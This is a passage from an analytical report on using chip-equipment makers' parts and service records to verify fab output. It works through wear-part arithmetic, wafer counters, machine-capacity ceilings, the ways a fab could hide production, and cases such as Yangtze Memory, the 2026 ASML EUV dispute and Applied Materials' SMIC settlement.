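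The number of passes per wafer is also uncertain. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012 put the number of patterned layers on a chip at 30 to 50, depending on the type. The type of lithography machine matters even more. A 7-nanometer process can need up to 34 patterning steps with DUV machines but nine with EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. An inspector who assumed the wrong type of machine could misjudge the number of passes by a factor of almost four.

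A fab could explain away its extra rings by overstating p, the number of etch passes per wafer. If it declared 37.5 passes instead of 30, then 1,500 rings would match 20,000 wafer starts exactly. The inspector would therefore need a figure for p that didn't come from the fab. They could buy a finished chip and cut it open to count the layers, but this would only give an estimate, because a layer doesn't reveal exactly how many passes went into it.

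Changes in stock could explain the whole gap. If the fab kept 300 of the 1,500 rings as spares, it used 1,200 and its declaration was true. But a fab that starts the year with 300 spare rings could order only 1,200, use all 1,500, and hide 5,000 wafer starts a month while its orders looked normal. It could also hide them by buying the extra rings from another supplier.

Inspectors could count the spare rings at the start and end of the year, if the fab let them into its stores and didn't keep a second store elsewhere. For some parts, they could avoid having to count spares by counting returns instead of deliveries. Cymer, for example, sold certain replacement modules at a lower price to customers who returned the used one. But many etch rings probably never go back to their maker.

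### Getting the error down

An inspector who compares a fab with its own past needs to know how much L and p have changed, but not their exact values. If the fab used 1,200 rings last year and 1,500 this year, with the same recipes and maintenance schedule, it processed about 25 percent more wafers, whatever the true life of a ring is. If L may have drifted by 3 percent and p by 2 percent, the combined error is 3.7 percent, including the random variation in both years, so a 25 percent increase would be unmistakable.

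The comparison needs a baseline year in which someone verified the output by other means. Without one, it can show only that output changed, and a fab that had always under-reported by the same proportion would look consistent. Inspectors might get their baseline by counting wafers inside the fab for a few months. A ring in continuous use lasts roughly 29 to 42 days at Koltonski's intervals, so three months of counting would cover at least two rings in a busy chamber. Inspectors would have to repeat the count after any big process change, which the fab would have to report or they would have to notice themselves.

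Combining several part types reduces the error in L. Etch rings, polishing pads and deposition targets wear out for different reasons, so an inspector who overestimates the life of one won't necessarily overestimate the others. With three part types and an independent 15 percent error in each lifetime, the average error in L falls to about 9 percent. The error in p doesn't shrink as much, because a wrong estimate of the chip's layer count would affect all three figures. If the whole 10 percent error in p is shared across the part types, the combined error is still 13 percent.

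Comparing several part types is probably more useful for spotting unusual stocks. If the estimate from rings is 25,000 wafer starts while those from pads and targets are both 20,000, the fab has most likely stored some rings or started changing them earlier. If all three estimates are 25,000, an innocent explanation has to account for parts that usually come from different suppliers. The inspector would also need those suppliers' records, since companies such as 3M sell pads but don't make the polishing machines.

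Reading a wafer counter on the machine removes the need for L and S in the calculation. ASML has collected such counts for some of its machines. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) reported in the presentation *EUV Industrialization* that no EUV machine exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2018 or 2019, but one did in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. To produce these numbers, ASML must have had annual wafer counts for individual machines. These were ordinary production machines at many customers' fabs. The presentation doesn't explain how ASML got the counts or whether every customer shared them.

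For DUV scanners, the laser could provide a similar count. Cymer's pay-per-pulse contracts included continuous monitoring of the laser, and Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* shows that this was already a large business. If a laser fires 6,000 times a second, the top rate in Cymer's filing, for eight seconds per wafer, each pass of a wafer through the scanner takes 48,000 pulses. A monthly bill for 4 billion pulses then means about 83,000 passes. The eight seconds is an assumption, and the true time depends on how much light the layer needs. At ten seconds, the count falls to about 67,000.

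An inspector may be able to avoid this problem by counting fields, the rectangles that the scanner exposes one at a time on a wafer, instead of pulses. A layer that needs more light takes more pulses but has the same number of fields. In 2015 Cymer was selling software that tracked the laser "with field-to-field resolution" (Photonics Online, 2015). If those data reach the maker, the inspector could divide the field count by the number of fields on a wafer, which is 96 in ASML's own speed test, to get the number of passes. The right divisor for a real product depends on the size of its chips, so the fab would have to disclose it or the inspector would have to measure a finished chip.

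Counters can also be wrong. Chang and colleagues set out to solve this problem for a deposition machine that sometimes fails to record all its operating hours, so the target runs out before the software expects it to. Their solution compares the machine's counts of wafers coated and kilowatt-hours used. A kilowatt-hour coats the most wafers when the film is thinnest. If that maximum is 100, for example, and the machine logs 150 wafers per kilowatt-hour, some of the energy must be missing from the records.

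An inspector could also use this test in reverse to look for missing wafers. If a machine can coat 50 wafers per kilowatt-hour even with the thickest film in the fab's process, but the records show only 40, either somebody has left wafers out or the machine has used energy for something else, such as preparing a new target. A cheating fab would have to alter its wafer and kilowatt-hour counts by the same proportion to pass the test.

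Counters also include test wafers that never become products, such as those in Intel's High NA total, and they count a wafer again when a fab strips and reprints it after a mistake. Both raise the estimate. An inspector can allow for them in p, which adds to the uncertainty in p.

The table compares these approaches. Its last column is twice the combined error, which an honest fab would exceed by chance about once in 44 years. The percentages are assumptions, and the rows for wear parts also assume that the inspector knows how the fab's stocks have changed.

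| What the inspector uses | Assumed errors | Combined error | Smallest excess that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings alone | 15% in L, 10% in p | 18% | 36% |
| Rings, pads and targets | 15% in each L, 10% shared in p | 13% | 26% |
| Wafer counters | 10% in p | 10% | 20% |
| Rings, compared with a verified year | 3% change in L, 2% in p | 3.7% | 7% |
| Wafer counters, compared with a verified year | 2% change in p | 2% | 4% |

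A check used alone would need to detect a discrepancy of about five percent, and only a wafer counter with a verified baseline can do that. Comparing rings comes close, but at a fab with 20,000 declared wafer starts, another 1,000 undeclared starts would use only 60 extra rings a year, few enough to hide easily.

### The ceiling set by the machines

Accounting for uptime lowers the maximum output that can be inferred from a fab's machine list. ASML gives two speeds for its NXE:3800E EUV scanner, the lower of which is 220 wafers an hour. At that speed and 85 percent uptime, ten scanners can make at most 10 × 220 × 8,760 × 0.85, or 16.4 million, exposures a year. At the twenty EUV passes per wafer assumed earlier, that is enough for about 68,000 wafer starts a month.

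If the fab in the ring example had these ten scanners, it would use 29 percent of the ceiling at its declared 20,000 wafer starts and 37 percent at 25,000, so the ceiling does not rule out either figure.

The 29 percent wouldn't look suspicious either. Maas and colleagues' figures imply that customers exposed about 52 million wafers on EUV machines in 2022, while the total number of machines shipped grew from 127 to 181. That year's newest model had a rated speed of 160 wafers an hour. If every machine had been that fast, with 85 percent uptime, average output would have been about 28 percent of the ceiling. The real share was probably somewhat higher, since many machines were slower models and some were still being installed. Even so, a large gap between the ceiling and actual output was normal, so an inspector couldn't treat it as a sign of hidden production.

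Rated speeds are hard to sustain. An EUV machine first exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022, which was 78 percent of what its rated speed would give over 24 hours. DUV machines show a similar gap. The record for the NXT:2000i, an immersion scanner, is 4,600 wafers in a day, according to ASML. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* page lists a rated speed of 295 wafers an hour for that newer model, or 7,080 a day, but gives its gain over earlier machines as only 400 to 500 wafers a day. If that gain is on top of the NXT:2000i's record, the NXT:2050i's best day would be around 5,100 wafers. An inspector who used record days instead of rated speeds would get a more useful ceiling on output, more than a fifth lower.

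A ceiling set too low is also a mistake, because an honest fab might exceed it. ASML rates the speed of its EUV machines at a standard amount of light per wafer, and a layer that needs less light can be exposed faster. Uptime also varies. SemiWiki put it at a little under 90 percent for EUV machines in 2022 and about 93 percent for the newest model, while ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* page gives more than 97 percent for a DUV immersion scanner. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that High NA machines reached 84 percent in July 2026. For the ten scanners above, raising uptime from 85 to 93 percent increases the ceiling to 17.9 million exposures.

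The ceiling is more useful for detecting declarations that are too high. A government might want to pass off chips from a secret fab as the output of a declared one. If the declared fab has three of these scanners, it can start at most about 20,500 wafers a month at 85 percent uptime. If it declares 30,000, either the declaration is false or the fab has undeclared scanners.

A ceiling can also show that some parts can't have been used up in production. In the ring example, 1,500 rings at 850 RF hours each would take 1.275 million hours of plasma. If machine records show that the fab has 130 etch chambers of the right type, running them every hour of the year would give only 1.139 million hours, enough to wear out 1,340 rings. Either at least 160 rings went somewhere else, or the fab is replacing rings before 850 hours. The inspector could reach this conclusion without knowing how many passes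 a ring lasts or how many each wafer needs.

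## When do service records fail to follow fab output?

Spare-parts and service sales follow fab activity, but only loosely. They fell when memory chipmakers cut production in 2022 and 2023, and they were growing fast by 2026, when most advanced fabs were full. Yet one large equipment maker reported record service revenue in the middle of the slump. A single fab's itemized records would probably match its output better than these company totals, but they can still fail to match it in several ways, most of which a fab could cause on purpose.

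### Service sales in the memory slump

Demand for memory chips dropped in 2022, so their makers ran their fabs below capacity. Those fabs should have worn out fewer parts as a result. Lam Research's accounts are a good place to look for this effect because memory fabs are among its largest customers.

Lam Research reported $1.89 billion of customer support revenue for the quarter ending in September 2022. It then fell almost without interruption, by 26 percent in total, to $1.40 billion in the quarter ending in March 2024 (Lam Research, 2024).

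| Quarter ending | Customer support revenue | Systems revenue (new machines) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $1.89 billion | $3.18 billion |
| December 2022 | $1.73 billion | $3.55 billion |
| June 2023 | $1.50 billion | $1.71 billion |
| March 2024 | $1.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| June 2024 | $1.70 billion | $2.17 billion |
| June 2025 | $1.73 billion | $3.44 billion |
| June 2026 | $2.47 billion | $4.25 billion |
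| September 2026 | about $2.49 billion | $5.73 billion |

Lam's managers blamed low utilization for part of the fall. In January 2023, they told investors that customers' underused factories were hurting "our spares and services business", according to call excerpts on the website Docoh. In Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), which covers the quarter to March 2023, chief financial officer Doug Bettinger said that memory customers' lower utilization had hurt both spares and service, while sales of upgrades and Reliant machines had risen.

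Support revenue that quarter was 7 percent lower than in the previous quarter but 14 percent higher than a year earlier. An inspector who looked only at the annual change would have concluded that Lam's machines were getting busier. Full-year figures are just as misleading. Lam Research (2023) reported support revenue of $6.73 billion for the fiscal year to June 2023, also up 14 percent, although quarterly support revenue had fallen in each of the last three quarters.

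One reason service records can fail to follow fab output is that Lam Research kept adding machines. Its installed base at memory customers had grown by nearly 40 percent since the previous downturn, and even a lightly used machine needs some upkeep. Lam reported about 90,000 chambers in the field at the end of 2023 and support revenue of $1.46 billion for that quarter, or about $16,200 per chamber. By June 2026, with roughly 100,000 chambers, the figure was about $24,700, or 52 percent more. If revenue per chamber were proportional to use, and every chamber was running at full capacity in June 2026, the average chamber would have been at 66 percent of capacity in late 2023. That's not absurd for a slump, but upgrades, Reliant machines and higher prices probably explain part of the rise in revenue per chamber.

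The timing of the recovery is also hard to match to output. In the *LRCX Q1 2024 Earnings Call*, held in October 2023, Lam Research expected spares, services and upgrades to benefit early as fabs got busier. Support revenue stayed low for two more quarters, then rose 22 percent in one quarter, to the $1.70 billion that Lam Research (2024) reported for June 2024. Fabs seldom raise output that much in three months. Support revenue grew by only 2 percent over the following year and by 43 percent the year after that, according to Lam Research (2026).

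The best evidence that service revenue follows fab output only loosely comes from Applied Materials. In August 2023 the company reported record service revenue of $1.46 billion, and an analyst asked how that was possible when memory fabs were running so far below capacity. Brice Hill, the chief financial officer, replied that the spares and other one-off business associated with utilization were "significantly lower". Sales of equipment for 200-millimeter wafers, which Applied then counted as service, had more than made up for the drop. Subscriptions, which cost the same when machines stand idle, also helped. Three months earlier, they had made up more than 60 percent of the company's service business, and customers renewed over 90 percent of them.

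By the summer of 2026, utilization and service sales were both high. Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) describes most fabs for leading-edge logic and for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, as running at full capacity. The company's service revenue was $1.8 billion, up 22 percent from a year earlier, with high demand for parts that customers buy outside a subscription. If these fabs stay full, further growth in their parts orders will have to come from new machines, heavier wear, higher prices or larger stocks rather than higher utilization. Lam's support revenue was almost flat from June to September 2026, judging by the totals in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026), while its sales of new machines rose 35 percent.

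Export rules also affected the figures. The United States tightened its controls on chip equipment for China in October 2022, just after Lam's support revenue peaked, so weak demand for memory does not explain all of the fall. Applied later had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in fiscal 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. That equals about 6 percent of the service revenue Applied originally reported for that year, though the affected machines may have kept running.

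Fabs can also cut their orders by drawing on their stock of spares. A fab that cuts its stock from three months' worth of parts to two over one quarter orders a third fewer parts that quarter, even if its machines are as busy as before.

Neither company publishes its customers' utilization alongside its service revenue, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the two move together. Sales of spares that customers buy as needed seem to move in the same direction as utilization. An inspector with itemized orders for one fab could exclude upgrades, subscriptions and other customers, which should remove much of the noise, but there is no public data set to test how much would remain.

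### Which way each failure pushes the estimate

Each problem in the table distorts an estimate of the fab's output or of its maximum output.

| What happens | Effect on the output estimate | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The fab stores spare parts | Too high, then too low once it uses them | A count of the fab's stores |
| The fab stores whole machines | Maximum output too high | No acceptance test on file |
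| The fab's staff or an outside firm do the repairs | Too low, if it relies on visits | Visits fall while parts orders hold steady |
| The fab buys used or copied parts | Too low | Original parts seem to last implausibly long |
| Chinese-made machines take over some steps | Too low | An up-to-date machine list |
| Parts or machines move between sites | Too high at one site, too low at another | Adding up all the owner's sites |
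| The fab runs development wafers | Too high | Batch records from inside the fab |

Only stored parts, moved parts and development wafers could make an honest operator look like a cheat. The other problems with parts and repairs make a fab look less busy than it is, which would help an operator who is cheating.

### Parts and machines in storage

Chinese fabs have a strong reason to stockpile, since the US Congress is considering a bill that would restrict the servicing of their machines. TrendForce considers larger stocks of components and spare parts at Chinese fabs one of the likelier short-term results (*U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance*, 2026). In October 2026 the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl reported that Chinese companies were buying Dutch chipmaking machines in large numbers before they lost access, possibly enough for three years (*Chińczycy rzucili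 się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata*, 2026).

Lam's sales to China have also been high. China's share of its revenue rose from 22 percent (about $850 million) in the quarter to March 2023 to 42 percent ($1.6 billion) a year later. In the quarter to September 2026, sales to China were $2.88 billion, or 35 percent of revenue. These figures don't separate machines from parts, or equipment bought for storage from equipment put straight into use. Nobody appears to have published a count of the spares that Chinese fabs hold.

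A large stockpile could make the annual estimate worthless. If the fab in the earlier ring example, which needs 1,200 rings a year, buys an extra three years' worth along with its normal supply, the maker's records show 4,800 deliveries that year. The estimate is then 80,000 wafer starts a month instead of 20,000. For the next three years the fab orders no rings and appears to be shut. The four-year average is correct, but checking compliance with a yearly production limit requires an accurate figure each year. The fab could also double its output at the start of those three years and not order more rings for 18 months.

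Stockpiling is less of a problem for items that can't be stored for long. A silicon ring can sit in its packaging for years, but rubber seals age and software licenses can expire, so inspectors could give these items more weight. Wafer counters on the machines would avoid the problem entirely. Applied Materials has connected more than 37,000 chambers to its AIx monitoring software, but it doesn't say how many are in China or how many send data outside the fab.

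Stored machines distort the estimate of maximum output. China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) cites a Wall Street trader who said Chinese companies built up a large stock of older DUV machines before the tightest controls began. An inspector working from sales records would count a crated scanner as capacity. The maker can usually tell that a scanner is not in use, because it has had no acceptance test. But a fab can also strip a crated machine for spare parts instead of ordering them from the maker.

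### Repairs and parts that bypass the maker

As a fab's technicians learn to maintain a machine, the maker's engineers visit less often. If the inspector treats visits as a measure of use, a fab with steady output will appear to be winding down. Parts orders are a useful check because a fab that does its own repairs still needs replacement rings. If visits fall by a quarter and ring orders stay level, the fab's technicians have probably taken over some of the work.

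Outside service firms are harder to allow for, because they may bring their own parts. TrendForce considers them a realistic option for Chinese fabs but doubts that they could fully replace the original makers on advanced machines, which depend on precision components, proprietary software and process settings. If that's right, routine work would disappear from the maker's records before difficult repairs did. Most of the information about wafer counts comes from routine work, because rings and pads wear out far more regularly than lenses break.

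Used and copied parts reduce the maker's sales without reducing the fab's output. Independent companies can make etch rings, for example, which are shaped pieces of silicon or a similar material. If a fab switches a tenth of its remaining purchases from the maker to copies every year, the maker's deliveries fall by 27 percent in three years while output stays the same.

An inspector can sometimes detect this from the fab's own declaration. If the fab in the ring example declares 20,000 wafer starts a month but the maker delivered only 900 rings that year, each ring would have had to last 8,000 passes. At 8.5 minutes of plasma per pass, that is about 1,130 hours, more than the usual 700 to 1,000. Unless the fab has found a way to extend ring life, it is drawing on a stockpile or another supplier, and the maker's records omit some of the rings it uses. The inspector would still not know how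 many rings came from elsewhere, so the true output could be 20,000 wafer starts a month or 30,000.

Tracking parts that are hard to copy, such as laser modules, is of limited help because a fab uses far fewer of them, which often makes the estimate noisier. If a fab needs an average of 20 of a certain module a year, and they fail independently, the yearly number will typically vary by four or five, or about 22 percent. For 1,200 rings that fail independently, the variation is about 3 percent.

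### Machines that no foreign company services

No foreign or international body receives the service records of Chinese equipment makers. When a fab moves work to their machines, the records that an outside inspector could hope to see no longer cover that work.

Suppose the fab in the ring example moves 9 of each wafer's 30 etch passes to Chinese-made chambers, leaving 21 on foreign ones. If output stays at 20,000 wafer starts a month, the fab needs 840 foreign rings a year instead of 1,200, and an inspector who still assumes 30 foreign passes per wafer would estimate output at 14,000. A cheating fab could raise its output to about 28,600 wafer starts a month while still ordering 1,200 foreign rings a year. An accurate machine list would reveal the new chambers, but the inspector would also have to find out which steps they perform.

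A fab's activity will show up in at least some foreign records as long as every wafer has to pass through a kind of machine that only foreign companies supply. In an advanced Chinese fab, the obvious candidate has been the immersion scanner. Even if every etch and deposition machine were Chinese, the scanner's laser pulse count would still rise with every wafer.

That may soon change. In July 2026 The Information reported that a Shanghai company had begun large-scale production of immersion DUV scanners. According to China Daily, a state newspaper that relayed the report, ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent on the news. But engineers cited in the same article expect it to take years to get Chinese machines working on production lines at companies like SMIC without losing a large share of the chips to defects. A trader quoted by China Daily added that EUV machines remained out of reach.

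Foreign records will therefore probably keep covering most advanced Chinese production for a few years, but they will become less complete each year. A fab with an old stock of foreign scanners and a growing number of Chinese ones would be hard to assess, because the inspector would need to know how the fab divides its layers between the two kinds, and only the fab has that information.

### The wrong site and the wrong wafers

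Parts and machines can end up at a different site from the one that ordered them. TrendForce describes how Chinese companies could buy equipment through older fabs that weren't on a restricted list and then change how they used it within the group. They could presumably do the same with spares. Service records would then make the older fab look busier than it was and the advanced one less busy. If the agreement covers only advanced chips, the records would understate the activity it covers.

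Combining the records from all of a company's sites removes the error caused by parts moving between sites, if the parts stay within the group, but it also makes the result less precise. A large company may run several processes, each with its own number of passes per wafer, and a modest amount of undeclared AI chip production could go unnoticed among millions of cheap chips. Records of service visits are more reliable here than parts orders because they identify the machine.

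Development wafers create the opposite error, making the estimate too high. A fab developing a new process runs thousands of wafers that it never intends to sell, and they wear out rings and pads like any others. If a fab starts 20,000 production wafers a month and the equivalent of 2,000 full development wafers, the estimate will be 10 percent above an honest declaration, twice the discrepancy that a check used alone would need to detect. The excess is likely to be largest at fabs that are trying to make advanced chips with DUV machines or to qualify Chinese equipment, which would get the closest scrutiny under an agreement.

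Service records also do not show how many chips are defective. A fab where 30 percent of the chips work uses as many parts as one where 60 percent work, but makes half as many usable chips. The share of working chips can also rise without any change in parts use. Applied Materials sells services intended to raise that share and says customers are getting results.

### Yangtze Memory after October 2022

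The case of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a flash memory maker in Wuhan, is close to a natural experiment. On October 7, 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China. Within days, Lam and the inspection-machine maker KLA withdrew engineers stationed at the company. In December, the US government added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

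Lam's record of visits to the fab presumably stops at that point. An inspector who took the missing visits to mean that production had stopped would have wrongly concluded that the fab had closed. Yangtze Memory released new solid-state drives in 2023, and in July 2026 a trader quoted in China Daily named it as one of two Chinese companies putting more pressure on the American memory makers Micron and Sandisk.

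How much the company has produced since 2022 is much less clear, because no verified count of its wafer starts appears to be public. Its output may have dropped for a year and recovered, or it may have grown throughout by using stored parts, its own technicians and Chinese machines. A company that competes with Micron must be making chips in quantity, but it could be starting 80,000 wafers a month or 120,000. The case shows that production can continue after American service ends, but not at what level.

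Some foreign suppliers' records may have continued. TrendForce notes that Dutch and Japanese suppliers have faced looser rules than American ones, and it lists Yangtze Memory among the customers Tokyo Electron could lose if controls tighten. Tokyo Electron therefore probably still does business with Yangtze Memory. But if Lam's etch machines broke down for lack of parts, the fab might move their work to Tokyo Electron's machines, which would then need more rings. In Tokyo Electron's records, a fab struggling to maintain output could look like one that was expanding.

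An inspector should therefore treat a period without service as missing data, not as zero activity. This makes parts records less useful for confirming that a fab has shut down, which is otherwise their best use. A lack of orders is good evidence of a shutdown only if the fab was free to order parts and had none in storage. At a fab under sanctions, inspectors would need other evidence, such as satellite images of waste heat or readings from the power supply.

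### Do equipment makers understand their customers?

Even complete records would be of limited use if the companies that keep them misunderstood what their customers were doing. Equipment makers claim to see far ahead because they sell and service the machines in every fab. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calls this foresight a myth in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?* (June 2022). He points out that all of them were very optimistic in 2018 just before orders slowed, and shares in Applied and Lam then fell by more than 40 percent.

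Patel also accuses equipment makers of getting their customers' technology wrong. ASML put 3-nanometer chips at about 300 million transistors per square millimeter, while he expected TSMC's to have about 200 million. ASML's figures would also imply that lithography accounts for closer to 30 percent of spending on fab equipment, but he estimates 22 percent. He thinks Tokyo Electron underestimated how quickly the cost of an advanced logic fab was rising.

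His doubts about forecasts soon looked justified. Lam's sales of new machines fell 52 percent between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. In April 2023 its chief executive, Tim Archer, admitted that the June quarter was turning out weaker than the company had probably expected at the start of the year. Applied now receives rolling eight-quarter forecasts from its largest customers, and some conversations extend to 2030, but customers can still change these plans.

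Most of this doesn't affect a check on past production. Lam can count the rings it shipped to Wuhan last March without predicting the memory market, and it can record that an engineer replaced a pump without understanding a chip's design. Customers also complain when an invoice is wrong, whereas a company that issues a false forecast loses some credibility with investors.

In one of Patel's more worrying examples, KLA told investors that three years after its introduction, the 10-nanometer process was as large as the 16-nanometer process had been at the same age. According to Patel, TSMC had by then converted nearly all its 10-nanometer capacity to 7 nanometers. KLA was wrong about what fabs had already produced on each process, which is much closer to what an inspector would ask. The mistake came from an investor presentation, and KLA's service files may well have been correct. But it suggests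 that even a company with machines throughout the industry can lose track of which process its machines are running.

Patel also argues that ASML overstates how many wafers its EUV scanners can process, because its figures often assume a light dose of 20 millijoules per square centimeter. Fabs tend to use more, and he had heard of Samsung using as much as 60. Tripling the dose roughly triples the exposure time, though not the time needed to load and align the wafer. If the inspector uses ASML's rated speed, they will overestimate the fab's maximum output, and a scanner running around the clock will appear to have spare capacity.

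Inspectors would do better to ask equipment makers for dated entries, such as part numbers, serial numbers and counter readings, than for an opinion on how much a fab is producing. They would have to work out the process and the light dose separately, from finished chips or measurements inside the fab.

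## What have equipment makers' records shown about fabs so far?

Equipment makers' records have shown who bought machines, when the machines shipped and roughly where they went. There is no known public case of the records showing how many wafers a fab made. They were most convincing when an American regulator obtained a company's internal files, and least convincing when ASML summarized its own records to defend itself.

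### The dispute over EUV scanners in 2026

The United States has blocked exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, met ASML's leaders and raised a concern that one of the machines had reached China anyway. ASML responded with a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", which it circulated among officials in Washington. Bloomberg reviewed the document and made the dispute public in June. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report.

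ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet, and that customers couldn't move a machine without its help because the handling is so specialized.

An EUV scanner would be hard to smuggle because of its size. It weighs about 180 tons and travels in roughly 250 crates on several cargo planes, according to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that anyone shipped a whole one to China.

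But the American accusation was partly about components. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had evidence of ASML sending China transport equipment and other items made for EUV machines. They wouldn't show the evidence, calling it too sensitive, and didn't say they had proof of a complete machine in China. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

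Little has come out since. In early July ASML had still received no evidence despite repeated requests, according to The Economist, though some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch government seemed unconvinced. *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), an internal note dated July 3, describes the Bloomberg article's contents as rumors. A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament that the Dutch authorities were taking no enforcement action at that time. He declined to say whether the United States had shared any evidence.

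By November the public argument had moved to the MATCH Act, the American bill that would restrict servicing in China. Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that his government opposed the bill's reach over foreign companies, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As of early December, Washington appears to have neither published its evidence nor withdrawn the claim.

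### Why ASML's inventory didn't settle the matter

ASML was defending itself, so it was not a disinterested witness. Sales of DUV machines, parts and services to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025. *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* (2026) argues that ASML would be unlikely to risk its permitted Chinese business, which it expected to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, for a single illegal sale. That is a good reason to doubt that ASML deliberately made such a sale. But with that much at stake, ASML would also have a reason to keep quiet if it found that a machine had gone missing, so its denial is weaker evidence than its motive for obeying the law.

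The accuser had interests too, since Lutnick's department signed a letter of intent in December 2025 to take a $150 million stake in xLight, an American startup developing a different light source for EUV scanners. Silicon Canals notes that xLight considers itself a partner of ASML and that no public evidence connects the investment to the dispute. Some European officials and executives also suspect Washington of pressing ASML to move more of its business to America.

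No outsider appears to have checked ASML's count of 340 EUV machines, but public figures allow a rough test. ASML says it had shipped 181 by the end of 2022. Reaching 340 by the spring of 2026 would mean shipping another 159, or a little under 50 a year, compared with 54 in 2022. The total is believable, but this test could not detect a discrepancy of even ten machines, and both totals come from ASML.

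Visiting a random sample of the machines would be a better test, though it would work poorly for a claim about a single scanner. Suppose that 17 of the 340 machines, or 5 percent, weren't at the locations on ASML's list. An auditor who checked 54 machines would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 17. If only one machine were missing, the auditor would have a 16 percent chance of finding it with 54 checks, and would need 323 checks to reach 95 percent.

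Auditors also can't use visits to find a machine that ASML left off the list. They would have to compare the list with the factory's production records or with a supplier's deliveries. For example, every EUV scanner needs mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, so the number of complete sets that Zeiss delivered, minus spares and sets waiting for assembly, should match the number of scanners. Zeiss isn't fully independent because it depends on ASML's orders, but the two companies would have to falsify their records together to hide a scanner from this check.

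ASML's claim about connectivity is the part of its answer most relevant to designing a check on fabs. It implies that ASML has a standing connection to every working EUV scanner. But a scanner can go offline for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut or work on the fab's network. If each of the 314 working machines went offline twice a year, ASML would have 628 interruptions to explain annually. An outsider would need the log of interruptions and the explanations for them, and ASML doesn't appear to have published either.

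The connection also can't be used to track the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably send no data. For those, the list is accurate only if the paperwork is right and nobody has moved the machines since. A buyer who wanted to study EUV technology might accept a machine that no longer worked.

A list of whole machines can't disprove an accusation about parts. Each scanner contains more than 100,000 components, so the 26 decommissioned ones had more than 2.6 million in total when new. Some experts in The Economist's article think that EUV components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Reuters reported a similar case in December 2025, in which a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Silicon Canals adds that the team copied components from older ASML machines bought secondhand.

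If that's right, ASML's denial could be accurate even though its technology had reached China. The denial covers only parts that ASML itself shipped and that were specially designed for EUV machines, so it presumably doesn't cover parts that fit both EUV and DUV scanners.

The biggest obstacle was that ASML had to prove a negative. If the officials had given it a serial number, it could have looked up who bought the part, who installed it and whether it ever came back. Without one, it could only assert that nothing was missing from a list it had drawn up itself. The officials may have had good reasons to protect a source, but an agreement that used makers' records would need to require beforehand that accusers give enough detail for the maker to search its files.

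None of this suggests that ASML's count is wrong, and a whole EUV scanner in China still seems very unlikely. But the dispute arose under favorable circumstances, which should worry anyone planning to rely on such records. It was about where a few hundred very large machines were, not how many wafers they had processed, and ASML watches its EUV scanners more closely than most machines in a fab are watched. A similar dispute over the output of a fab full of old DUV scanners would be much harder to resolve.

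### Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC

In February 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials for illegally exporting equipment to SMIC, as Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters. The investigators had the company's internal documents rather than a summary prepared for the investigation.

The machines were ion implanters, which add atoms to the silicon. Until September 2020, Applied built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sent them straight to SMIC. That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, told Applied it needed a license to ship such equipment to SMIC. Applied began sending partly built modules to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested them and shipped them to China. In December, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, which extended the license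 requirement to everything covered by American export rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) contains 56 charges. Fifty-four concern completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118 million in total. The other two concern attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each.

Much of the evidence in the order comes from Applied's own files. On the day of the BIS letter, the company's trade group emailed senior executives that Applied could no longer export or reexport certain American items to SMIC. The next day, a manager at the subsidiary that runs the Gloucester plant told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS also describes ordinary sales paperwork. SMIC bought each set of modules as a single item and received a bill for it, and the papers on the shipping containers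 listed SMIC as the customer and China as the destination.

Applied's records are more persuasive than ASML's inventory because employees wrote them to run the business, before they knew an investigator would read them, and because they incriminated Applied. ASML wrote its inventory in response to an accusation, and the inventory cleared the company. An inspector who can choose should therefore ask for old invoices and emails before asking for a statement.

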